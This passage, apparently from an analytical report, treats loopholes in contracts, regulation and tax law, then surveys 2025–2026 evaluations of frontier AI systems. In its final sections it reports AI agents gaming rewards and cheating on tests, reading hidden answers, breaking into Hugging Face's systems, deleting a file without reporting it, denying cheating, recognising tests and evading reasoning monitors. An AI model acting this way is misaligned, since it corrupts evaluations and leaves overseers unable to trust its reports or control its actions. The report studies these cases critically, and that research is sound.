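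In Jehiel and Newman's account, loopholes arise because principals who use a safe contract don't see the evidence that they need it. In Ayotte and Badawi's simulation, loopholes come from successful learning, so more experience won't necessarily remove them. The simulation explains why experienced parties might be especially exposed to loopholes, though it doesn't show that J.Crew's clauses evolved this way.

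Lenders responded with a clause called a J.Crew blocker, which typically stops a borrower from moving important intellectual property to "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which aren't subject to the contract's restrictions. In 2024, the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a subsidiary that was still subject to those restrictions but hadn't guaranteed the loan. It then borrowed against the property from its own private equity owner. A blocker that mentions only unrestricted subsidiaries doesn't prevent such a transfer.

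### What the repairs needed

These repairs usually stopped the exact move that prompted them, but more repairs kept being needed because most of them blocked one move without removing the incentive behind it. Bidders still wanted to divide up the licences at low prices, and a borrower in difficulty still wants to pledge the same trademark twice.

How quickly the designer could change the rules also mattered. CAISO could ask FERC for a change that took effect on the day of the request, so JPMorgan could use most of its strategies for only a few months. The FCC had to wait for its next auction. Lenders can improve their next contract, but they can't change one they have signed unless the borrower agrees.

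Officials also had to work out what each move was. The bid digits were easy to interpret once an official noticed that they matched market numbers. JPMorgan's bids were harder. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the operator's own monitoring with detecting them. When the monitors asked why the firm bid as it did, its representatives didn't mention the make-whole payment, but internal presentations that investigators later obtained did. The regulators were only a few months behind and could understand each move once they saw it, although a critic quoted in American Banker's *JPMorgan to Pay $410 Million in U.S. FERC Settlement* thought that manipulators were always "10 steps ahead of the regulators".

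Even a monitor who couldn't follow the steps would have noticed the money going to plants that had hardly run before. Limits on payments also helped, as limits do with banks' risk models. CAISO capped the price of a plant's minimum output at twice its estimated cost, which limited what JPMorgan's first strategy could earn per megawatt-hour. But the midnight strategy used a part of the rules that let JPMorgan ask for $999.

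### High prices without an agreement

Competition law depends even more on identifying the move. In the United States and the European Union, rival firms break the law if they agree to keep prices high. If each firm watches the others and decides by itself not to undercut them, prices may be just as high, but the firms have generally done nothing illegal. This gap was tolerable while people set prices, because several sellers usually find it hard to keep prices high without talking, but pricing software may be better at it.

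Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 a day until the rival responds, and then both earn $600. Undercutting brings in an extra $500 if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about $20 if the rival's software responds within an hour. An owner who expects the faster response has little reason to cut the price, even though the two stations have no agreement.

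In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs could learn by themselves to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Critics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when a program could also learn from what it would have earned at prices it hadn't charged.

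Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, they found no change in profit margins when stations without local competitors adopted the software. In places with two stations, margins didn't change when only one used it, but rose by 28% when both did. If the software had raised margins only by estimating demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs had to learn. The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see which stations had the software and inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes.

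In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each copy to pursue its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. They were higher when the researchers warned against actions that would reduce profits than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. A manager might innocently write either statement. The models' notes often mentioned a wish to avoid a price war, and prices rose when the researchers inserted this concern into the notes.

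The experiment used a small artificial market, whereas real firms face changing costs, new competitors and customers who learn. GPT-4's training data may have included textbook accounts of price wars, so it may have recognised the situation rather than discovered the strategy, though the difference matters little to customers. Developers have since released far more capable models, and the study doesn't show whether these would keep prices higher or find undercutting more profitable.

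Governments have so far acted mainly against shared pricing software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to competing landlords using data they supply. In 2025 the company agreed to limits on its use of the landlords' recent private data. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts the use of common pricing algorithms. These measures work where rivals pass information through the same company, but the two copies of GPT-4 saw only each other's past prices.

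The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing programs rather than depend on finding an agreement between firms. Officials would test a program by feeding it a rival's price cut and seeing whether it retaliated, much as Calvano and his co-authors did. They wouldn't need to know what anyone intended or follow the program's reasoning, but they might struggle to recognise retaliation if the program spread it over many products or delayed it for weeks. A capable enough program might also behave differently when it detected a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

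## Legal standards applied after the fact

FERC's general ban on manipulation let it pursue JPMorgan without a specific rule against each move. Courts in many areas of law also wait until they know what somebody did before deciding whether it was acceptable. A designer who relies on courts doesn't have to foresee the agent's moves, but somebody has to recognise a bad move afterwards.

### Rules and standards

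A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A rule can run to hundreds of pages or fit on a road sign, and a court applying a standard can weigh many circumstances or only one.

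The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to work out and $1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there will be more than 100 cases. A move that nobody has foreseen needs a standard because nobody could have written a rule for it.

People have to guess how a court will apply a standard, so they may follow it less closely than a clear rule. An agent who predicts courts very well wouldn't have this difficulty, and could use his predictions either to stay within the law or to find harmful acts that a court would allow.

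### Terms that nobody wrote down

Judges also supply missing terms in contracts. In *The Moorcock*, an English case of 1889, a ship at a wharf settled on hard ground at low tide and was damaged. The contract didn't mention the river bed, but the court held that the wharf's owners had implicitly promised to take reasonable care to find out whether it was safe. American law imposes a duty of good faith in every contract, though English law has no such general duty. In these cases a judge decides what the contract left open, rather than the party who holds a residual control right.

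A judge may find a gap in a contract even when its text covers the situation. ALCOA agreed to sell aluminium to Essex at a price tied to a public index of wholesale prices, but its costs then rose faster than the index. The contract still gave a definite price, but in 1980 a federal judge accepted that nobody had foreseen the divergence and excused ALCOA from the agreed terms. Chung and Fortnow (2016), in *Loopholes*, call this a subjective gap. A judge's power to fill such gaps can protect a principal, but an agent who argues better than everyone else in court could also use it to get out of a clear bargain.

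### Tax schemes that comply with the text

Tax law depends heavily on judgements made after the fact. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) distinguishes tax planning, which a court would uphold, from tax avoidance, which a court would reject if the tax authority challenged it. Neither involves fraud, unlike tax evasion. American judges reject some schemes by looking at their substance rather than their form. Many other countries have a statute called a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the authority deny a tax benefit even if the taxpayer complied with every specific provision.

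Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule in its tax law since 1988. Courts ask whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer had a genuine non-tax purpose for it, and whether it defeated the purpose of the provisions it used. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this test in *Deans Knight* in 2023.

The company in that case had about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions, but no income to deduct them from. Canadian law restricts the use of old losses after someone acquires control of a company, which normally means enough votes to elect most of the board. An investment firm called Matco paid $3 million for a stake that it could convert into most of the equity but only 35% of the votes. Their agreement severely limited what the company could do without Matco's consent. Matco then found it a new business. The company raised $100 million from the public, invested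 in corporate debt and used its old losses to offset the income.

Seven of the eight judges denied the deductions, even though nobody had acquired control in the ordinary legal sense. They reasoned that Parliament wanted to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses in another business, and that Matco had obtained the equivalent of control by contract. Parliament hadn't listed this kind of arrangement, but the judges could work out why the restriction existed and what the agreement did.

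Courts sometimes allow surprising combinations of tax rules. In *Summa Holdings*, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe, the owners of an exporting business used Roth IRAs, retirement accounts that grow tax-free, to own special companies whose export commissions Congress had exempted from tax. The business deducted the commissions it paid these companies, and the money built up untaxed in the accounts. The Internal Revenue Service argued that the commissions were really dividends, but an appeals court allowed the scheme because Congress had deliberately created both tax breaks.

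It is harder to measure how much avoidance general rules prevent. Åsa Johansson and colleagues at the OECD found in 2017 that multinational companies shifted less profit where countries had stronger anti-avoidance rules. Their measure combined several kinds of rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a general one. Countries that adopt strict rules may also enforce tax law more vigorously in other ways.

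Deterrence also depends on the penalty. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax and the tax authority catches one such scheme in three. If the court only takes back the saving, the taxpayer still gains $6.7 million on average. In 2024, Canada added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the scheme. In this example, that penalty would reduce the average gain to $5.8 million. Eliminating the gain would take a penalty of $20 million, twice the tax saved.

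### Building agents that respect unwritten terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because law and custom fill their gaps. They borrow an example from AI safety research, in which a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation. She would probably also feel guilty.

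Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need to read and predict how a community would judge an act. They think programming in the community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even the vase example has no single right answer. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should perhaps break the vase. But those people may consider it sacred and believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover.

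Penalties imposed from outside seem hard to transfer to AI systems, so one proposal is to give these systems a counterpart to guilt. The designer would make the system assign a loss to any act that it predicts people would judge wrongful.

This is a claim about how to build an agent, and it doesn't imply that standards will deter an agent who has no such inner loss, even if someone can enforce every penalty. Suppose the vase is worth $500 and walking around it takes $5 worth of the worker's time. A worker who fears only the bill will walk around the vase if he has a 50% chance of having to pay. If he can make the cat look responsible and cut that chance to 0.5%, he expects to pay only $2.50, so he knocks the vase over. A worker who would feel $50 worth of guilt about breaking it walks around it in both cases.

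Better prediction therefore helps the worker with a conscience see what others would object to, while the worker without one can use it to see what he can get away with.

If the inner loss depends on how people would react to what they see, the robot can avoid the loss by hiding the broken pieces. The designer therefore also has to make it depend on how people would react if they knew everything the robot knows. She would have trouble checking this, because she doesn't know all of that herself.

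### When a longer list gives less protection

Chung and Fortnow show that when a designer lists every bad act she knows of and adds a general standard to cover the rest, the list can weaken the standard. They start from James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, who in 1788 opposed adding a list of rights to the American Constitution. He feared that people would conclude that the government could violate any right not on the list.

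A legal maxim supports this inference by treating the mention of one thing as excluding others. Chung and Fortnow argue that judges apply the maxim selectively, after asking whether the lawmaker probably thought of the case. They cite an 1892 case about a New York church that had hired an English pastor. A statute banned contracts to bring foreign workers into the country and listed exceptions for actors, singers and domestic servants, among others, but not for pastors. The Supreme Court ruled for the church. On Chung and Fortnow's more charitable reading, the justices thought Congress had overlooked pastors.

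In their model, a legislator knows of one bad act and thinks there is an even chance that a second exists. The act that later comes before a judge is equally likely to be good or bad. If the law doesn't name it, she can rule at once or deliberate. Suppose deliberation gives the right answer 95% of the time, but she dislikes the effort as much as a 25% risk of error. With the remaining 5% risk of error included, deliberating is as bad for her as a 30% risk.

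If the law bans whatever is unfair without naming any acts, a judge deliberates because ruling at once would be wrong half the time. If the law names the one bad act, she allows an unnamed act without deliberating, since she would be wrong only about 20% of the time.

| Law | What the judge does with unnamed acts | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Names the bad act | allows them at once | 12.5% |
| Bans unfair acts and names none | deliberates | 5% |
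| Names the bad act | deliberates anyway | 3.1% |

The legislator would prefer the last row, but he can't get it. He does better to leave out the act he knows about.

Adding a sentence saying that the list is incomplete doesn't help the judge infer how much the legislator overlooked. A legislator who had thought of more acts could add the same sentence just as easily, and he would have reason to, because he too wants the judge to deliberate. The actual Bill of Rights contains such a clause, the Ninth Amendment, and courts have rarely relied on it.

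The result depends on deliberation being a burden to the judge but not to the legislator. If good legal software reduced the effort until the judge minded it only as much as a 5% risk of error, she would deliberate under either law, and the legislator could safely list the act he knew.

The model also draws the act at random, whereas a capable agent chooses it. If the list omits a second bad act and the judge allows unlisted acts without deliberating, the agent can choose that act every time. This makes the list more dangerous, unless the judge realises what the agent is doing and starts to deliberate.

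### Loopholes as agenda manipulation

In *A Theory of Loopholes*, Katz (2010) rejects the assumption behind most of these remedies, that loopholes arise because a law's text fits its purpose badly. He compares legal rules to voting rules, and lawyers who exploit loopholes to a chair who chooses the order of votes.

Suppose the three members of a committee rank plans A, B and C differently. From best to worst, the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A chair who wants C can hold the vote between A and B first and then put the winner against C. If she wants A, she can start with B and C. She breaks no rule, and wording the rules more clearly wouldn't stop her. Katz uses Kenneth Arrow's theorem to argue that all reasonable voting rules are open to such manipulation, and he thinks the lawyer deserves no more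 blame than the chair.

If Katz is right, judges can't always help the designer by looking for the law's purpose, because purposes may conflict. Congress wanted to encourage both exports and retirement saving, which helped the taxpayers in *Summa Holdings*. But courts can sometimes defeat a clever sequence of steps by comparing only its start and end, as the judges did in *Deans Knight*. J.Crew's combination of harmless-looking clauses resembles Katz's voting example fairly closely. Other loopholes are ordinary oversights, as when the employer with the pedometers didn't think of dogs.

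### What the judge has to be able to do

A standard protects a principal from a much cleverer agent only if somebody notices the harm. The accounting firm PwC sold a scheme for bringing foreign profits to the United States untaxed. The scheme relied on a 1974 IRS ruling that gave certain shares a tax value of zero. A low value normally hurts taxpayers by increasing their taxable gain when they sell. But another provision taxed foreign subsidiaries' holdings of American shares based on that value, so a value of zero meant no tax. The IRS withdrew the ruling only in 2006, after the scheme came to light.

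Blair-Stanek and colleagues want the IRS or Congress to require taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers find with AI tools unavailable to the general public. The IRS already requires taxpayers to report some schemes because of how advisers sell them, for instance on condition of secrecy. A reporting duty would let officials examine a scheme without finding it first, but an agent who expected to go undetected might not report it.

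The judge then has to understand the act. In the example from Chung and Fortnow's model, the general ban works well because the judge is right 95% of the time when she deliberates. If that figure falls below 87.5%, the legislator does better to name the one act he knows about and accept that the judge will allow the rest. If she can't tell good acts from bad ones at all, a general ban is no better than tossing a coin. An agent who out-thinks the judge may be the only one who can explain his act to her and who knows what a safer alternative would have cost.

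Finally, the court has to be able to undo the harm. Tax is a favourable case because the harm is a sum of money, which a court can recover years later. The Supreme Court decided *Deans Knight* fourteen years after the company sold its shares to the public. But a court can't make a published secret confidential again or bring back someone who has died. A large fine may deter an agent who expects to pay it, but it can't reverse this kind of harm if he acts anyway.

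### Searching for loopholes first

Governments could also look for loopholes before anyone uses them. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed building software called Shelter Check to do this. A judge's clerk would upload a draft opinion, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax. The judge could then narrow the opinion. Congress and the IRS could check draft laws and rulings this way too.

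Checking drafts is much easier than searching the whole law. If a scheme combines two legal texts and 100,000 already exist, checking a new text against them takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair takes about 5 billion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues worry that private advisers can afford the larger search more easily than the IRS or academic researchers can.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025) tested language models on 36 known tax schemes. They gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal. A tax expert gave 11 of its 36 answers the top grade, which meant the scheme worked legally and made commercial sense.

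One of these schemes appeared to be new. In a simplified version, a taxpayer owns 90% of an investment fund that holds two opposite bets. One bet loses $100 and the other gains $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss for tax purposes. Other investors put in enough money to reduce his share to 10%, and the fund then closes the winning bet, which gives him a taxable gain of $10.

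*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) says that the strategy would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it. If so, existing standards would protect the government from a scheme its rules hadn't anticipated.

The models were worse at recognising when a scheme would fail. When the researchers changed a step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 at least arguable, and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. Tax officials using such models would have had to sort through many false alarms. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

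Other researchers translate laws into formal logic. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods, while logical rules detected it more reliably.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) formalised selected laws from several countries and had a program try many ways of organising a multinational company. They compared structures that did business in the same countries, which should have had similar profits after tax. Some kept far more than others, and the most profitable relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions that belong to a well-known avoidance scheme called the Dutch Sandwich. The method can flag a loophole that nobody has described to it, but people still have to choose and interpret the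 laws.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations, removed later amendments that had closed loopholes, and trained a language model to score highly under the older versions. They didn't ask it to look for loopholes, but its strategies matched 61% of the missing amendments. Each time a strategy succeeded, the system added a ban. In five longer runs, the model kept finding loopholes for 100 rounds, and some of its later strategies reused an earlier trick in a form that complied with the wording of the bans.

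The 61% figure calls for some caution because the model may have read about these loopholes during its original training, and sampling many answers from the model before its later training matched 54%. The matching could also be too loose, since one short paragraph of advice on cheap air travel counted as a match for nine of ten amendments. The simulation is more informative about repeated bans than about standards, because it had no judge who could reject a strategy because it defeated a regulation's purpose.

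Liu and colleagues suggest using such training to test regulations before they take effect, with experts checking the results. If officials added a ban for each loophole they found, the law would grow longer, and Chung and Fortnow's judge might become more willing to assume that it allowed everything else. Officials could avoid this by narrowing the draft provision that created the loophole, but only if they found the loophole before the provision became law.

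## What evaluations of frontier AI systems have recorded

A developer or government institute that tests an AI system writes a rule in advance, setting a task and deciding what will count as success. The score then helps inform judgments about what the system can do and whether to release it. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators repeatedly found systems raising their scores in ways the tests didn't allow. Such shortcuts are clearly common, but it's much less clear that the systems are out-thinking the test designers, because many of the tests had faults that a fairly ordinary agent could have exploited.

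### Rewards in training and offers in a contract

An economic agent works because he expects payment. Developers instead train an AI system by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts, and adjusting it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* credits many recent gains in AI reasoning to a version of this training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards measurable results, and links the same method to reward hacking.

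An AI system can't turn the job down, so the participation constraint has no counterpart, and the system usually gets nothing for passing a test after training. If a shortcut passes a training task 60% of the time and honest work passes 20% of the time, training will strengthen the shortcut, and the system may keep using it later, even where it gains nothing. A principal who finds a loophole can change the payment and expect the agent to respond the next day, but a developer who finds one may have to train the system again.

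This weakens the analogy with contracts more than the analogy with selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on faulty measures don't require an agent that wants anything, so they can apply to training, which selects behaviour by its score. In Baker's and Carroll's models, agents compare what they expect to earn from different actions, and it's unclear whether a trained system does that.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run that Anthropic rolled back. Its agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The disclaimers could have spread in training simply because they scored well, even though we would say that people who behaved this way under a contract knew the measure better than its designer. The remarks to reviewers suggest that the agents had learned something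 about how they were scored, though trial and error could produce those too.

### Three time horizons for one model

The research organisation METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up (METR, 2026). The model's measured time horizon depends on how one counts the attempts that involved cheating.

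| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally uses the first method, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The 11.3 hours could be too high if some cheating went undetected, or too low if the model could have legitimately completed some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, but it had to rely on the general trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied.

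In some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden code that contained the expected answer. Both gave it knowledge of the measure that the designers hadn't intended it to have. Exploiting a bug that only the agent has noticed is an action the designer didn't foresee, so these cases still count as unforeseen actions if they are put down to bugs in the test software. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. A better reason for caution is that METR could tell what the model had done once it looked, so the designers had missed these moves but could still understand them.

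METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on private information.

### Looking up the answers

Some of the earlier cases took little ingenuity. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in late 2025 that agents were searching the internet for solutions to published security exercises. A later audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues found that 16 of 464 successful attempts at the exercises (3.4%) relied on public solutions or overwriting the tests. A group at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on a well-known programming benchmark by making every test report a pass. Because people designed that trick, it is evidence of how weak the benchmark was, but not of what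 a system would do unprompted.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had tried to cheat in AISI's own security tests at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as taking any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, which doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. It ran each of five models 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 of its 475 runs. An automated monitor counted the attempts, and AISI treats its counts as minimums.

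More capable models cheated neither more nor less often in these tests. AISI concludes that training methods matter a lot, as well as capability. In its most striking case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and one model responded by trying to get into AISI's own systems from outside. The attempt failed. AISI described a more serious incident in August, and pointed out that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, as it normally did in such tests.

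### Planted temptations

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tries to avoid broken tasks by planting an opportunity to cheat in tasks that appear possible. For example, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and data in the image refers to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the reference doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. The table shows cheating rates in three of the ten categories and the average across all ten.

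| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 100% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 55% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 40% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 15% | 78% |

The designers knew about the openings and had planted most of them, so the benchmark measures how readily a system uses an opening and is a weak test of whether it can find one that nobody thought of. Skill at searching still made some difference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the clues than three newer models did, and they cheated less often once they had found one. Greater capability could explain why the newer models found more clues, but their higher rate of cheating may have more to do with changes in training.

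Cheating rates also vary widely with the setting. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases when it ran in Meta's own software and in 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. Telling agents to submit their own work often reduced it too, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after that reminder.

Phan and colleagues argue that an agent can be at fault for reading a file that nobody told it to leave alone, because an interviewer doesn't have to list every forbidden act. They add that a ban would hint that somebody was checking. At least one agent seems to have understood the expectation without being told. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step. This makes it hard to model as an economic agent, which is assumed to act on its own conclusions.

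The security company Gray Swan published the newest figures, from a similar comparison, in December 2026. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios, and some of what it counts as reward hacking could be carelessness. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

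### A mistaken theory of the scorer

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test's scoring program worked than for the answers themselves. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

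So the agents put enormous effort into a measure they misunderstood. They resemble the Melbourne buyers, who lied because they misjudged the sellers. Better knowledge of the scorer might have made this attack pointless, though it could also have made cheating easier. The test's designers clearly hadn't planned for the break-in.

Faulty tasks explain part of the cheating. The benchmark paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. But the instructions were clear about which method the agents could use, so the faulty tasks don't explain why they broke the rules when they could have reported that they were stuck.

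The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The same model features in METR's June test and in AISI's, so these are not three independent cases. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. The answer matters for the analogy with contracts because, if training strengthened a general habit of attacking scorers, a better rule for the next test wouldn't remove it.

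### Recognising a test

Some AI systems can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's engine software could. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

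This model also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. OpenAI may have trained it to cheat less, but a model could also get a low rate by recognising tests. A system that cheated in 20% of ordinary tasks, but never when it recognised a test, would cheat in only 0.8% of tests if it recognised 96% of them. A system that cheated in 0.8% of all tasks would get the same score.

CheatBench offers some evidence against the more worrying reading, because agents that voiced suspicion of a test cheated no less than agents that didn't. But the comparison counts only suspicion that agents expressed, and Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as often aware that it is being tested without saying so. A blatant temptation might also make an agent both more suspicious and more likely to cheat, which would hide any restraining effect of suspicion.

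AISI found that when asked, models didn't reliably admit to attempts at cheating, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. Some denials may have come from honest misunderstandings of the rules.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was so overt. OpenAI had caught it and told METR, which suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, in case training had taught it to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that training may already be accidentally teaching models to avoid detection. Wang and Huang's conjecture about agents that degrade their own evaluation raises a similar concern, but a falling cheating rate is poor evidence for the conjecture.

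### What OpenAI reported about its own models

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. On CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 47%. The two results are compatible because reading a planted answer, as in CheatBench, is different from attacking the wrong computer. OpenAI may have reduced the behaviour it measured more than related behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check this, since OpenAI designed the test, ran it and chose what to publish.

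Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work to users. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

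This looks like Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, with persistence improving while restraint lagged. But Jain didn't say that one caused the other, and she gave no rates. Her account also doesn't show that the model calculated better than its designers or knew their measures better than they did, since OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release. It is still one company's description of one model. But OpenAI dropped a planned product because of those tests, which makes this admission easier to believe than a perfect score in a launch announcement.
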